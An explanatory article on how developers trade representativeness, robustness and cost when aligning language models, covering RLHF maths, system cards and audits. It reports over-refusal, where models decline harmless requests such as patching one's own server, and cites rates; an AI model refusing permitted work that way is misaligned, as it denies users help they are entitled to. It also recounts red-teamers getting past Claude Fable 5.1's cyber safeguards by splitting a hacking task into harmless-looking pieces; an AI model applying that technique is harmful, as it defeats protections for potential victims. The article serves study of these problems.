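# Making a model's trade-offs between competing alignment goals visible to auditors

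## What is traded, and which documents could show it

A company that builds a large language model also has to train it to be useful, decline harmful requests, and treat its users fairly. This work is usually called alignment, and its budget is limited. Suppose a developer has money for one more round of paid human work. It could hire annotators, who compare and grade the model's answers, from twenty more countries so that the model learns from a wider range of people. Or it could pay testers to spend the same hours looking for prompts that make the model do harm, and then train the model against those prompts. Both are sensible uses of the money. Users see only the finished model, so they cannot tell which option the developer chose.

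The same pool of workers can do both kinds of work. Anthropic engages crowd workers through outside platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", according to a short paragraph in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The company does not state there how many workers it used, where they live or how their hours were divided between the tasks. When Anthropic released the earlier Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, listed the training data and methods as undisclosed.

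### How a model learns from human feedback

Developers build a language model in two broad phases. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any piece of writing, but it has no particular tendency to help the user or to refuse a request for bomb-making instructions.

Later training supplies those habits, most famously through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe it in three stages. First, people write examples of good answers, and the model learns to imitate them. Second, annotators choose the answer they prefer from each of many pairs, and a separate model, the reward model, learns from these choices to give preferred answers higher scores. Third, the language model writes answers, the reward model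 scores them in place of the annotators, who could not grade so many, and training adjusts the language model to produce answers that score higher. A penalty keeps the language model close to where it started this stage, because without one it will find answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes.

The reward model gives each answer a single number, so the developer has to decide how to combine the views of annotators who disagree, commonly by majority vote or a weighted average. The developer also decides who the annotators are, how strict to make the penalty, which attacks to train against, and which checkpoint (saved version of the model) to release. Companies add other methods on top of RLHF, such as Anthropic's training towards a written "constitution" that describes how its models should behave, but somebody still has to make decisions like these.

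### The properties that compete

Representativeness is how closely a model's behaviour reflects the values of all the groups it serves, not just those of the majority or the annotators. Sahoo and colleagues imagine an answer that annotators in San Francisco mark as helpful because they like its blunt confidence, while annotators in Tokyo mark it as harmful because it is rude by local standards. A model that learned only from the San Francisco annotators would serve Tokyo badly. Their formal definition covers only how close the reward model's estimate comes to the value that the population, on average, places on the model's behaviour. A reward model could get that average exactly right while a tenth of the population received answers they hated, so it makes sense to check how each group fares as well.

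Robustness is how well good behaviour holds up under attack, corrupted data or unfamiliar conditions. Anthropic contracted a firm, Trajectory Labs, to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards against hacking. Its testers spent roughly 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the goal openly, but were less effective when the testers split a task into pieces that each looked defensive or educational. In four sessions the testers produced a working exploit, though only with help from a second, weaker model that supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable 5.1's contribution, which would make the breach less alarming.

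Cost covers wages, testers' time and computing. A developer that wants 1,000 comparisons from each of 40 countries has to pay for 40,000. Sahoo and colleagues use a stricter notion, tractability, which requires that data and computation not grow explosively as the problem gets bigger. They argue that no RLHF system can fully achieve representativeness, robustness and tractability together, and they call this a trilemma.

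A wrongful refusal, or over-refusal, is a refusal of a harmless request. For example, a model might decline to help a programmer patch a known flaw in her own company's server because the request looks like hacking. Having a model refuse more is the obvious way to make it harder to misuse, but some of the extra refusals will be of harmless requests like hers. Anthropic reported this pattern for Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026. In tests of cyber-related coding requests, the model refused malicious ones much more reliably than its predecessor but also over-refused more often.

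The same trade-off appears within a single model when only its instructions change. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on harmful and harmless requests in seven languages, once with no system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before a conversation) and once with nearly the same prompt it uses on its consumer site. With the prompt, the share of harmful requests that the model handled safely rose from 94.67% to 99.53%, but wrongful refusals also rose, from 0% to 0.34%. The 0.34% doesn't measure how often customers are wrongly refused, because Anthropic ran both tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production, and Anthropic says its separate filters for cyber requests block some benign uses.

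### Model cards and system cards

Developers have two usual places to record such things. The older is the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed it as a one- to two-page record to accompany a released model. Its nine sections include basic details, intended use, test data, results, ethical considerations and caveats. The main innovation was to break results down by group. In the paper's example of a program that detects smiles in photographs, the breakdown showed that "smiling" verdicts were wrong far more often for older men than for any other group.

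The original model card proposal also addresses trade-offs. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a surveillance system, whose operators may care most about not missing anyone, while the people it watches may care most about not being picked out by mistake. They recommend that the card list all the error rates and explain which ones the developer prioritised and why. However, *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) found that developers mostly document capability and reliability and overlook matters such as fairness.

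A system card covers more than the model. Meta introduced the format in February 2022, according to *AI System Disclosures* (2024), a review by NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency. Meta reasoned that a model seldom works alone. The same image classifier might help to flag harmful posts in one product and recommend posts in another, and a card about the classifier would not explain either product. Similarly, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and differ only in the safeguards around them, so a document about the weights alone could not show how they differ.

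The leading companies' system cards have since grown into long release documents. Anthropic's card for the two models runs to more than 200 pages and covers topics including risk, security, alignment and capabilities. The cards can also change after release. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and amended it six days later, with a public change log, partly to clarify which alignment tests OpenAI had built after training.

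Both formats share a weakness in that the developer writes them. When Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, they wrote that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of its creator, and they doubted that standards could soon prevent misleading cards. Gaps are also hard to interpret. Meta's card for the first LLaMA model gave percentages for each source of training data, but for Llama 2 the company mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. The NTIA observed that readers faced with such differences struggle to "distinguish obfuscation from unknowns".

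### What an audit adds, and who carries it out

Mitchell and colleagues named third-party audits as one complement to the card. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) defines an audit as a comparison of a product's actual behavior with clearly stated expectations, standards and claims. A developer that never writes down what it gave up in a trade-off has therefore given auditors no claim about that trade-off to check.

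*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for closer scrutiny of the most capable models. It proposes that outsiders verify a company's safety and security claims, and judge its practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to unpublished information. It argues that public documents are not enough because they rarely let a reader work out the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. The list does not include whose values the model reflects, so an audit on this plan could examine one side of the developer's budget decision closely and ignore the other.

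Much also depends on who the auditor is. Internal auditors, who work for the developer, can see nearly everything and are well placed to get problems fixed, but the public seldom learns what they found. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field, cites Amazon as an exception. In 2018 the public learned that the company had dropped a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. Internal auditors are also exposed to pressure. Raji and colleagues point to Google, which dismissed researchers on its AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models.

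Outside auditors hired by a company work under a contract that can shape what they look at and what they may publish. HireVue, a firm that screens job candidates, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA, then put the report behind a nondisclosure agreement and was criticized for misrepresenting its findings. In a more open arrangement, researchers paid by the screening company pymetrics examined its code and published their full methods and results. Other academics still objected when pymetrics marketed the work as a "third-party audit", because the company had funded it and several of its employees were co-authors.

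Independent outsiders have no contract with the company. The news organisation ProPublica analysed a tool that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending, and showed that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The tool's maker could not veto that finding. But such outsiders generally have to rely on information they can gather themselves.

The label "third-party" does not reliably separate these cases. *Who Audits the Auditors?* uses it for audits done without a contract. Raji and colleagues report a convention of applying it to ostensibly independent firms hired for the audit, and note that such a firm may still not count as external if the company pays it. A reader who sees the label in a system card still needs to find out who paid, what the auditors could see, and who decided what to publish.

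### Results, processes and choices

A developer can disclose three sorts of thing about a trade-off, and each calls for different evidence.

"The model refuses 3% of harmless requests" is a claim about a result, and anyone with access to the released model can check it by writing a set of harmless requests, sending them in and counting the refusals. The refusal rate they find will depend on the requests they choose and, as the Fable 5.1 figures show, on the system prompt, so a mismatch means little unless the developer has stated its test conditions.

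"Annotators came from 40 countries" is a claim about how the model was made. Hiring those annotators would have left contracts, payment records and annotation logs, so someone with access to the company's files could check the claim. Inspecting or questioning the finished model would not settle it.

The statement "We rejected a version that served more groups but was easier to attack" contains three claims: that the version existed, that it scored better than the released model on representativeness but worse on robustness, and that the developer rejected it because it was less robust and not, for instance, because it cost more to run. Outsiders can't test the second claim by querying the version, because the developer never released it. The third claim is about what people were thinking, and the best evidence for that is whatever they wrote down at the time.

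A developer's choices were easier to inspect in the kind of model Mitchell and colleagues had in mind. A smile detector produces a score, and the developer picks the threshold above which the score counts as a smile. Raising the threshold yields fewer false alarms but more missed smiles. They suggested that a digital model card should ideally include a slider showing the error rates at every setting. The same released model can be run at any threshold, including those the developer rejected. With a language model, changing the mix of annotators or the amount of attack training produces a different set of weights, and the developer releases only one set to the public.

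A result can also be mistaken for a choice. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as a "Pareto improvement" over the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in handling unsafe requests safely and avoiding unnecessary refusals, which means that it got better at one without getting worse at the other. That statement would be true whether or not OpenAI had turned down a checkpoint of Astra that refused even fewer harmless requests but was slightly less safe.

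Anthropic came closer to disclosing a choice with Fable 5.1. It said it had chosen "a wider safety margin" for its cyber filters because the model had become more capable in that field, and it accepted that the filters would still block some benign work. An outsider can therefore see what the company gave up and why, but to judge whether the trade-off was reasonable, they would also need to know how a narrower margin would have performed, both against attackers and for the programmers whose work is now blocked.

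Rejected versions of a model can sometimes be tested. Anthropic saves snapshots of a model during training. It evaluates the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise, but it has also let external evaluators test versions with and without harmlessness training. However, companies set the terms of such access, and Brundage and colleagues note that developers can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. A developer can also choose to describe a poor rejected version, which makes the released model look like the obvious choice.

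Some rejected options never become models. If a developer has money for only one more round of human work and decides before training to spend it on attack testing instead of extra annotators, the developer never collects those annotators' comparisons and no checkpoint reflects their views. Even an auditor with full access would find, at most, a budget line or meeting minutes recording the decision. Finding out what the other model would have been like would require paying for the annotators.

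## How training gives up one property for another

Developers usually choose between serving more people and resisting more attacks indirectly, through decisions that look technical: who compares the answers, what to do when those people disagree, how much weight to give each goal, and how far training may move the model from where it started. Any of these decisions can leave some group of users much worse off.

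### Who compares the answers

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that builds an assistant for American high-school students applying to college. The company asks its customers which answers they find more helpful. Some answers mention the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and would rather read about something else, so training makes the assistant mention the grant less. The richer students gain slightly, while the poorer ones lose information they need to work out how to pay for college.

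Suppose that 80% of the customers are richer, and that mentioning the grant makes an answer one point less useful to each of them but 20 points more useful to each of the others. Mentioning it raises average usefulness by 3.2 points but loses 80% of the comparisons, because a comparison records only which answer someone prefers, not how strongly.

The mix of annotators affects a reward model's accuracy even when the minority is fairly large. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with conflicting preferences, then trained reward models on different mixtures of the two. With equal numbers, the reward model predicted 70.4% of the second group's choices. When the first group was twice as large, that fell to 48.8%, and at ten to one it was 42%, worse than chance. Accuracy for the first group rose only from 66.8% to about 72%.

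Developers have a reason to prefer a uniform pool of annotators, since people who disagree produce noisy data. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that annotators disagreed with each other 37% of the time in HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons from Anthropic, and that researchers attribute much of this to random error. Sahoo and colleagues argue that developers select annotators with similar backgrounds to get cleaner labels, and so end up with a narrower range of values.

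### Merging the votes

If 70% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, a developer can pass that split on to the reward model by keeping every vote. If the developer instead records only the majority's choice, A always wins in the training data, and no later setting can recover the 30% preference for B.

Weighting annotators by how often they agree with their colleagues, as Sahoo and colleagues describe, falls somewhere in between. If 70% of annotators prefer A and 30% prefer B, each annotator who prefers A gets a weight of 0.7 and each who prefers B gets 0.3. A's weighted vote is then 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and B's is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the 70/30 split becomes roughly 84/16 before the reward model is trained.

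### What the reward model learns

Suppose the developer keeps every vote. The reward model then learns by making the following quantity, its loss, as small as possible:

L(φ) = −Σ ln σ( r_φ(x, y⁺) − r_φ(x, y⁻) )

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ is the answer the annotator preferred and y⁻ is the one they rejected. The reward model gives an answer y the score r_φ(x, y), where φ stands for all the model's adjustable numbers. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the gap between two scores into a probability. ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ sums over every comparison in the data. The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the choices annotators made.

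If 70 of 100 annotators prefer A and 30 prefer B, and g is A's score minus B's, the loss is −70 ln σ(g) − 30 ln σ(−g). This is smallest when σ(g) = 0.7, so g = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.847.

At this point the minority view is still recoverable, because anyone who knows the reward gap can work back to the 70/30 split. But the gap would be the same whether the 30% were a community with different values or scattered people who clicked carelessly. The reward model can't distinguish the two cases, so the developer has to decide which it is.

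### The weight on each goal

Developers want their models to be both helpful and harmless, but these goals sometimes conflict. One approach is to train a reward model for each goal and take a weighted sum of their scores. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) uses such a sum, with one weight λ per reward model, for the case where the reward models represent different people's preferences. The weights are explicit numbers that a developer could record and an auditor could ask for.

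The weighting is harder to see when a developer pools the data and trains a single reward model. Annotators judged half of the HH-RLHF comparisons on helpfulness and half on harmlessness, and a reward model trained on the whole set cannot identify which standard applied to which pair. The proportion of each kind of comparison then sets the weighting, as λ would, whether or not the developer intended it to.

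Siththaranjan and colleagues measured how mixing helpfulness and harmlessness data affects reward models. They gave the models pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into misbehaving. A reward model trained only on helpfulness data scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 52.4% of these pairs, and it correctly identified which of two answers people found more helpful 72.6% of the time. For a model trained only on harmlessness data, the figures were 3.7% and 49.5%. A model trained on both had results in between, at 25.1% and 68.2%.

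Developers can also change these numbers without changing the mixture. The same researchers trained a reward model to estimate a range of scores for each answer, which shows where the two standards conflict, and then marked down answers with a wide range. One version preferred the harmful answer in only 13.4% of pairs, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness. It was about half as vulnerable as the ordinary mixed model and two percentage points less accurate. Adding more harmlessness data would probably have given a much worse trade-off.

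### The penalty for moving away from the starting model

In the last stage the language model learns to write answers that score well, subject to the penalty that keeps it near its starting point. Training looks for the model π that makes this as large as possible:

E[ r_φ(x, y) ] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

π is the language model being trained, or more exactly the probability it gives each possible answer. E is an average over the training prompts x and the answers y that π writes to them. π_ref is the starting model. D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π_ref. To compute it, divide the probability π gives an answer by the probability π_ref gives it, take the logarithm, and average over the answers that π writes. It is zero if the two models behave identically. The developer sets β, the penalty per unit of divergence.

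This problem has an exact solution, which Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use to show where minority views go. The best model gives each answer with a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) × e^(r_φ(x, y)/β). For the two answers in the example, that comes to:

odds of A over B = (odds in the starting model) × (0.7/0.3)^(1/β)

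If the starting model gives A and B equally often, its odds are 1. With β = 1, the trained model gives A 70% of the time and B 30%, matching the annotators' votes. With β = 0.1, the ratio 0.7/0.3 is raised to the tenth power, so the odds become about 4,784 to 1 and the model gives A about 99.98% of the time. The annotators, their votes and the reward model are the same in both cases, so lowering β is enough to nearly eliminate the minority's answer.

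The starting model matters too. This table shows how often the trained model gives answer B, the one that 30% of annotators preferred:

| β | Starting model gives B 50% of the time | Starting model gives B 10% of the time | Starting model gives B 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.8% | 8.6% | 88.4% |
| 1 | 30% | 4.5% | 79.4% |
| 0.5 | 15.5% | 2.0% | 62.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.02% | 0.002% | 0.19% |

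With a high β, the trained model mostly keeps the starting model's behavior, and with a low β it mostly favors the answer most annotators preferred. It reproduces the annotators' split only when β is 1 and the starting model gives the answers equal probability, and Xiao and colleagues regard the second condition as practically impossible for a real language model. According to Slocum and colleagues, published work typically sets β between 0.01 and 0.1. They calculate that even at 0.1, an 80/20 split among annotators becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001%.

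These figures describe the mathematical optimum, and real training may stop before reaching it. Xiao and colleagues say that stopping early reduces the distortion but can't remove it, because the training target is still wrong. The result depends only on the ratio of reward to β, so a developer who doubled both β and every reward would end up with the same model. An outsider would therefore learn very little from a document that gave β without the scale of the rewards.

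It's also not obvious that a model *should* give B 30% of the time. Suppose users split 70/30 like the annotators, and each receives one answer at random from the model. Under the 70/30 policy, 58% of them get the answer they prefer (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If the model always gives A, 70% do. If the 30% made mistakes, always giving A is clearly better. The case for keeping B is stronger on a contested political or moral question, where a model used by millions of people could do some damage if it never mentions one side.

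Developers who want to keep more variety can change the penalty. Slocum and colleagues divided it into two settings, one for variety and one for closeness to the starting model. Their method can in theory reproduce the split among annotators exactly, apart from the starting model's influence. Quality dropped as variety increased, however, so the method worked best between exact reproduction and ordinary training. Xiao and colleagues replaced the penalty with one designed to match the reward model's preferences. This reduced the mismatch by 29% on Llama-2-7B and 41% on OPT-1.3B, both small open models.

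### The alignment trilemma

All of this concerns particular settings. In November 2025, Sahoo and colleagues made a much broader claim, that beyond a certain point no choice of settings can help. Their trilemma has three formal definitions:

- **ε-representativeness.** Every person h in a population places some value V_h(π) on the model's behaviour. A model is ε-representative if the average of V_h(π) over the population differs by no more than ε from the estimate derived from the reward model.
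- **Polynomial tractability.** The number of training examples must grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, 1/ε and the logarithm of 1/δ, where δ is the permitted chance of failure. The amount of computation must grow no faster than a polynomial in the number of examples and the size of the problem.
- **δ-robustness.** Take a random disturbance from some set of attacks, corrupted data and changed conditions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the population's average value for the model must stay above a minimum acceptable level, V_min.

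Sahoo and colleagues expect the three to conflict once the population is large and the set of disturbances is rich. They put the number of operations needed for representativeness and robustness together at

Ω( κ · 2^d / (ε² n δ) )

where Ω means "at least on the order of" and d is the number of dimensions needed to describe the context of a request. The important part is 2^d, which doubles with every extra dimension. At 50 dimensions, about where they think the problem becomes unmanageable, it is already around 10^15.

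They say developers collect between 1,000 and 10,000 comparisons, largely from Western, educated and rich populations, while true global representation would take 10 million to 100 million. They put today's systems at a δ of about 0.1 to 0.2, which they call partial robustness, and at an ε of more than 0.3 to 0.5 across cultures. On this view, the industry has chosen robustness and low cost over representing the values of the rest of the world.

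### Does the trilemma hold up?

Sahoo and colleagues give no proof that 2^d operations are needed, although they write in the abstract of their position paper, from a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, that they "prove" it. They state the bound in a list of contributions, without a theorem or derivation, and don't define κ. Elsewhere they use n for the population size. If n means the same thing in the bound, the minimum number of operations falls as the population grows, which is the opposite of what they argue.

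Sahoo and colleagues are more cautious in their limitations section. They describe their reasoning as "complexity sketches" that may overstate the resources needed in particular cases, and say they have no empirical validation of where current models fall. So the values of ε and δ for today's systems are guesses. The range for the number of comparisons also looks out of date, because the version of HH-RLHF that Xiao and colleagues used has 112,000 training examples, more than ten times the top of that range.

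Under the paper's definitions, a model can be ε-representative and still ignore a minority, because only the average counts. It can even be ε-representative when everybody dislikes it, as long as the reward model's scores accurately reflect the dislike. For example, if a model refuses every request, attacks can't change its behaviour, it takes almost no resources to train, and a survey would quickly show how little people value it. Only V_min, the minimum acceptable value, stops this useless model from meeting all three conditions, and the paper doesn't specify how high V_min should be.

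Estimating one average is also cheap. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives the number of randomly chosen people needed to pin down an average of ratings between 0 and 1. To get within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes

ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 18,400 people.

This holds whether the population is a small town or the whole world. The developer needs numbers near the paper's 10 million only to estimate the average for each of about 1,000 separate groups. That takes around 18.4 million people, or about 53 million to be 95% confident in all 1,000 estimates at once. Estimating each group's average is reasonable, and probably closer to what most people mean by representation, but the definition doesn't require it.

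Even then, the number of people needed depends on how much the groups overlap. The ratings of a woman over 60 who lives in Tokyo, for example, count towards three groups. If each of the 1,000 groups makes up at least 5% of the population, the same arithmetic gives roughly a million people instead of 53 million.

These sums give only a lower bound on what training a real model would require. They assume that the raters are a random sample of humanity, which no annotation company can supply, and that they rate one finished model, whereas a reward model has to score answers nobody has rated. Still, none of the quantities in them grows like 2^d. If an exponential barrier exists, it must come from the search for a model that withstands every attack, and that part of the argument most needs a proof.

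Finally, a stronger β penalty increases the minority answer's share in the 70/30 example. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 takes answer B from 0.02% to 30%, and B's share rises with β in every column of the table. Sahoo and colleagues claim the opposite. They describe a company that strengthens its penalty to cope with noisy data, and write that this "pulls the model back toward majority preferences" and erases the minority view.

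A strong penalty for departing from the starting model can suppress a view that the starting model neglects and the annotators favour. Suppose the starting model has absorbed a view that dominates the internet and gives it 99% of the time, while 70% of a new and broader pool of annotators prefer another answer. If the starting model had favoured neither answer, training with β = 1 would produce the annotators' preferred answer 70% of the time. Here it produces that answer about 2.3% of the time, because the penalty keeps the model close to its starting behaviour. The penalty doesn't push a model towards the annotators' majority, and a developer who raised or lowered β without checking which answers the starting model and the annotators favour could easily make things worse.

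### What researchers have proved about merging preferences

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that when groups of annotators have different preferences, a single reward model learns an average of those preferences, weighted by each group's share of the data. The model's error for each group has a lower bound, which rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share shrinks. Collecting more data from the same mixture of people does not remove this minimum error.

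They also derive a lower bound on how far the finished model falls short of the best model for that group. This bound is proportional to 1/β², so it gets smaller as the penalty gets stronger. The actual shortfall may not shrink with it, but the result casts some doubt on the idea that the penalty is what erases minorities.

Their remedy is to learn a separate reward model for each group, then train the language model to do as well as possible for whichever group is worst off. In one test, on a pool of simulated users split ten to one between majority and minority, the model trained this way beat its starting model in 60% of the minority's comparisons, up from 45.1% with ordinary training. The majority's figure also rose, from 55.1% to 57.5%. The test was small, with 60 simulated users in the training data, but it shows that helping a minority doesn't always make the majority worse off.

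Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that ordinary reward modelling implicitly uses a voting rule: with enough data and randomly chosen pairs, a reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats another answer from the pool. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of its rivals 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 60%. B beats A only 40% of the time but beats C every time, so its count is 70%. The reward model puts B first, even though most annotators prefer A to B. If C were removed from the pool, the model would put A first.

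B may well be a good compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But the winner depended on whether annotators happened to see C, an answer that everyone thinks is worse than B. To understand why a model favours B, someone would need to know which other answers were in the comparisons and who the annotators were.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses a measure called distortion to show how much a developer can lose by relying on comparisons. Distortion is the average usefulness of the best possible model divided by that of the model a training method produces, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users might get half of the usefulness they could have had.

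The result depends on how reliably people choose the answer that is more useful to them. Gölz and colleagues call this quantity β, but it has nothing to do with the penalty, so γ is a safer letter here. If one answer is worth 1 to someone and the other is worth 0, they pick the better one 73% of the time when γ = 1 and 99.3% of the time when γ = 5. With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

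(γ/2) × (1 + e^(−γ)) / (1 − e^(−γ))

which is about 1.08 for γ = 1 and 2.53 for γ = 5. Oddly, more reliable choices make the problem worse. Someone who wavers between two answers reveals that they don't care much, and someone who always picks the same one could care a little or a lot.

In the proof, a small minority love one answer and get nothing from the rest, while a large majority mildly prefer any other answer. With the right group sizes, every comparison between two answers splits 50/50. The data then look like coin tosses however many people the developer asks, and no method can find the answer that would do the most good. The Pell Grant example has the same structure.

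Some of what current training gives up is due to the method, because methods differ in how close they get to this limit. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, uses no reward model and looks for a model that no rival model would beat in a majority of comparisons. Gölz and colleagues prove that it reaches the limit exactly. Ordinary RLHF has about twice that distortion or more when γ is large, and if training penalizes moving away from the starting model, the distortion can grow exponentially with γ.

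The limit also assumes that the model treats everyone the same. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) let the model use what it knows about each user to give different groups different answers. Their method achieves the same guarantee for every listed group at once, even when the groups overlap. The number of comparisons it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but also in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group. On people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. In the 70/30 example, a model that could tell the two kinds of user apart could please all of them. But the developer has to name the groups in advance, and the model has to know each user's groups, which some users may not like.

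Robustness to dishonest annotators matters when annotators have an interest in the result. Under Borda count, for instance, an annotator can gain by dishonestly marking down a strong rival to their favourite answer. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single dishonest annotator can make one existing method almost arbitrarily bad. It also shows that, with k annotators, any method under which nobody can gain by lying can, in the worst case, deliver no more than 1/k of the best achievable average benefit. This limit stems from a classic voting theorem that a rule nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

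This result is the closest in the literature to a proved conflict between robustness and representativeness, but it is much narrower than the trilemma. It concerns dishonest annotators, not jailbreaks, and describes only the worst case. Under extra assumptions about the range of behaviour open to the model, Kleine Buening and colleagues offer a median-based method that leaves annotators little to gain from lying and approaches the optimum as the number of annotators and the amount of data grow.

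### A checklist instead of a law

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies from 2018 to 2026, also uses the name "Alignment Trilemma", but for a weaker claim. Its three properties are whether a method improves the score it targets, whether that score is a valid proxy for what people want, and whether the improvement lasts under attack and in new conditions. Ulurmak and Kurban present these as an engineering checklist and deny that one property must always be sacrificed. They write that a method can improve all three in a particular setting, and that whether it has done so must be measured.

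Their list doesn't include cost, so they don't directly refute Sahoo and colleagues, but their view fits the evidence better. The cautious reward model and the max-min method both gained a lot on one property with little or no loss on another. Sahoo and colleagues themselves see "vast room for improvement" before today's systems reach any theoretical limit, and want developers to be required to disclose where their systems stand.

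Even a correct impossibility result would describe only the frontier, the set of options in which no property can improve without another getting worse. A developer whose model is well short of the frontier can't blame that result for how the model treats minorities. The developer may have taken β from an earlier paper, settled disagreements by majority vote because that was simple, and never tried the alternatives.

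## Measuring what was given up

A score for one model shows how that model performs, but finding out what a developer gave up by choosing it requires running the same tests on the alternatives. This comparison needs a number for each property, and none of the usual numbers fully captures the property it is meant to measure.

### A number for each property

A simple measure of representativeness is the gap between the best and worst served groups. The developer asks people in each group whether the model's answers are acceptable, then subtracts the lowest share who say yes from the highest. If the highest share is 90% and the lowest is 72%, the gap is 18 points.

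A smaller gap isn't always an improvement. A second model that satisfied 80% and 71% would have a gap of only 9 points, but it would satisfy fewer people in both groups. The gap also depends on which groups the developer lists, and small samples inflate it. If a model satisfies exactly 80% of people in each of 20 groups and the developer surveys 100 people per group, chance alone will typically produce a gap of about 15 points between the highest and lowest results.

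To measure robustness, developers usually run a fixed set of attacks and report the share that succeed. That share depends heavily on the set. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on Claude models that had ordinary safety training but no extra filters. About 14% of one set of attacks succeeded, and 86% of another. The two tests used different attacks and different grading rules. Even against a model without safety training, only about 16% of the first set succeeded, probably because the testers had changed the meaning of many questions to get them past filters.

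The results also depend on how success is defined. In the same project, testers submitted 113 reports of attacks, each aimed at ten forbidden questions. Nine reports succeeded on more than six questions when an answer needed only half the detail an unrestricted model would give, but none succeeded on more than five when it needed full detail.

A model can be safe by refusing everything, as OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* points out, so developers need the wrongful refusal rate as well as the attack success rate. The average rate over everyday traffic can be tiny even when people in one line of work are often wrongly refused. For example, Sharma and colleagues found that their filters' false alarms were more noticeable on chemistry questions. The rate also leaves out answers that aren't refusals but are too vague to use.

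Dollar figures make cost look easier to measure than it is. Annotation costs roughly the number of comparisons times the price of each, plus recruitment and checking. Computing costs include a one-off cost for training and an ongoing cost while the model is in use. A filter that checks every conversation adds to the ongoing cost, so a developer that reported only training costs could make the filter look almost free. Budgets also leave out the time users spend rewording requests that were wrongly refused.

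### Estimating the frontier

A developer can use these numbers to estimate the frontier of its options. It trains several versions of the model that differ in one respect, such as the share of safety examples in the data or the weight on each goal, and runs the same tests on each. It then discards any version that another version matches or beats on every measure and beats on at least one. The remaining versions make up the estimated frontier.

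Here is an invented example with three training runs. Lower is better in every column.

| Run | Group gap | Attack success | Wrongful refusals | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 points | 4% | 3% | $1.0 million |
| B | 9 points | 7% | 3% | $2.5 million |
| C | 19 points | 5% | 4% | $1.2 million |

C is worse than A on every measure, so a developer that picks A over C gives up nothing. A developer that picks A over B accepts a group gap 9 points wider in exchange for 3 more points of attack resistance and $1.5 million in savings.

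Auditors can't tell from the table whether A was the right choice, because there is no agreed rate for trading points of group gap against points of attack success. They also can't tell whether A and B were the best runs available. If a different training method had produced a 9-point gap and 4% attack success for $1 million, without more wrongful refusals, there would have been no need to choose between A and B.

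Detecting differences this small also requires large tests. With 200 attacks, success rates of 4% and 7% are 8 and 14 successes, a gap that could easily be luck. With 2,000 attacks they are 80 and 140, which chance almost certainly doesn't explain. Large tests are expensive, especially with human attackers. Sharma and colleagues paid $95,000 to people who spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking a single prototype.

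*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, shows why developers should change one thing at a time. Its developers increased the number of harmful prompts behind their refusal examples from 50 to 465, and over-refusal nearly doubled. But they kept the amount of general training data fixed, so its share of the mix fell from about 49% to 10.6%. Either change could have caused the increase in over-refusal. They then trained six versions with the same 1,539 refusal examples and 280 helpful ones, and varied only the share of general data, from 10% to 60%.

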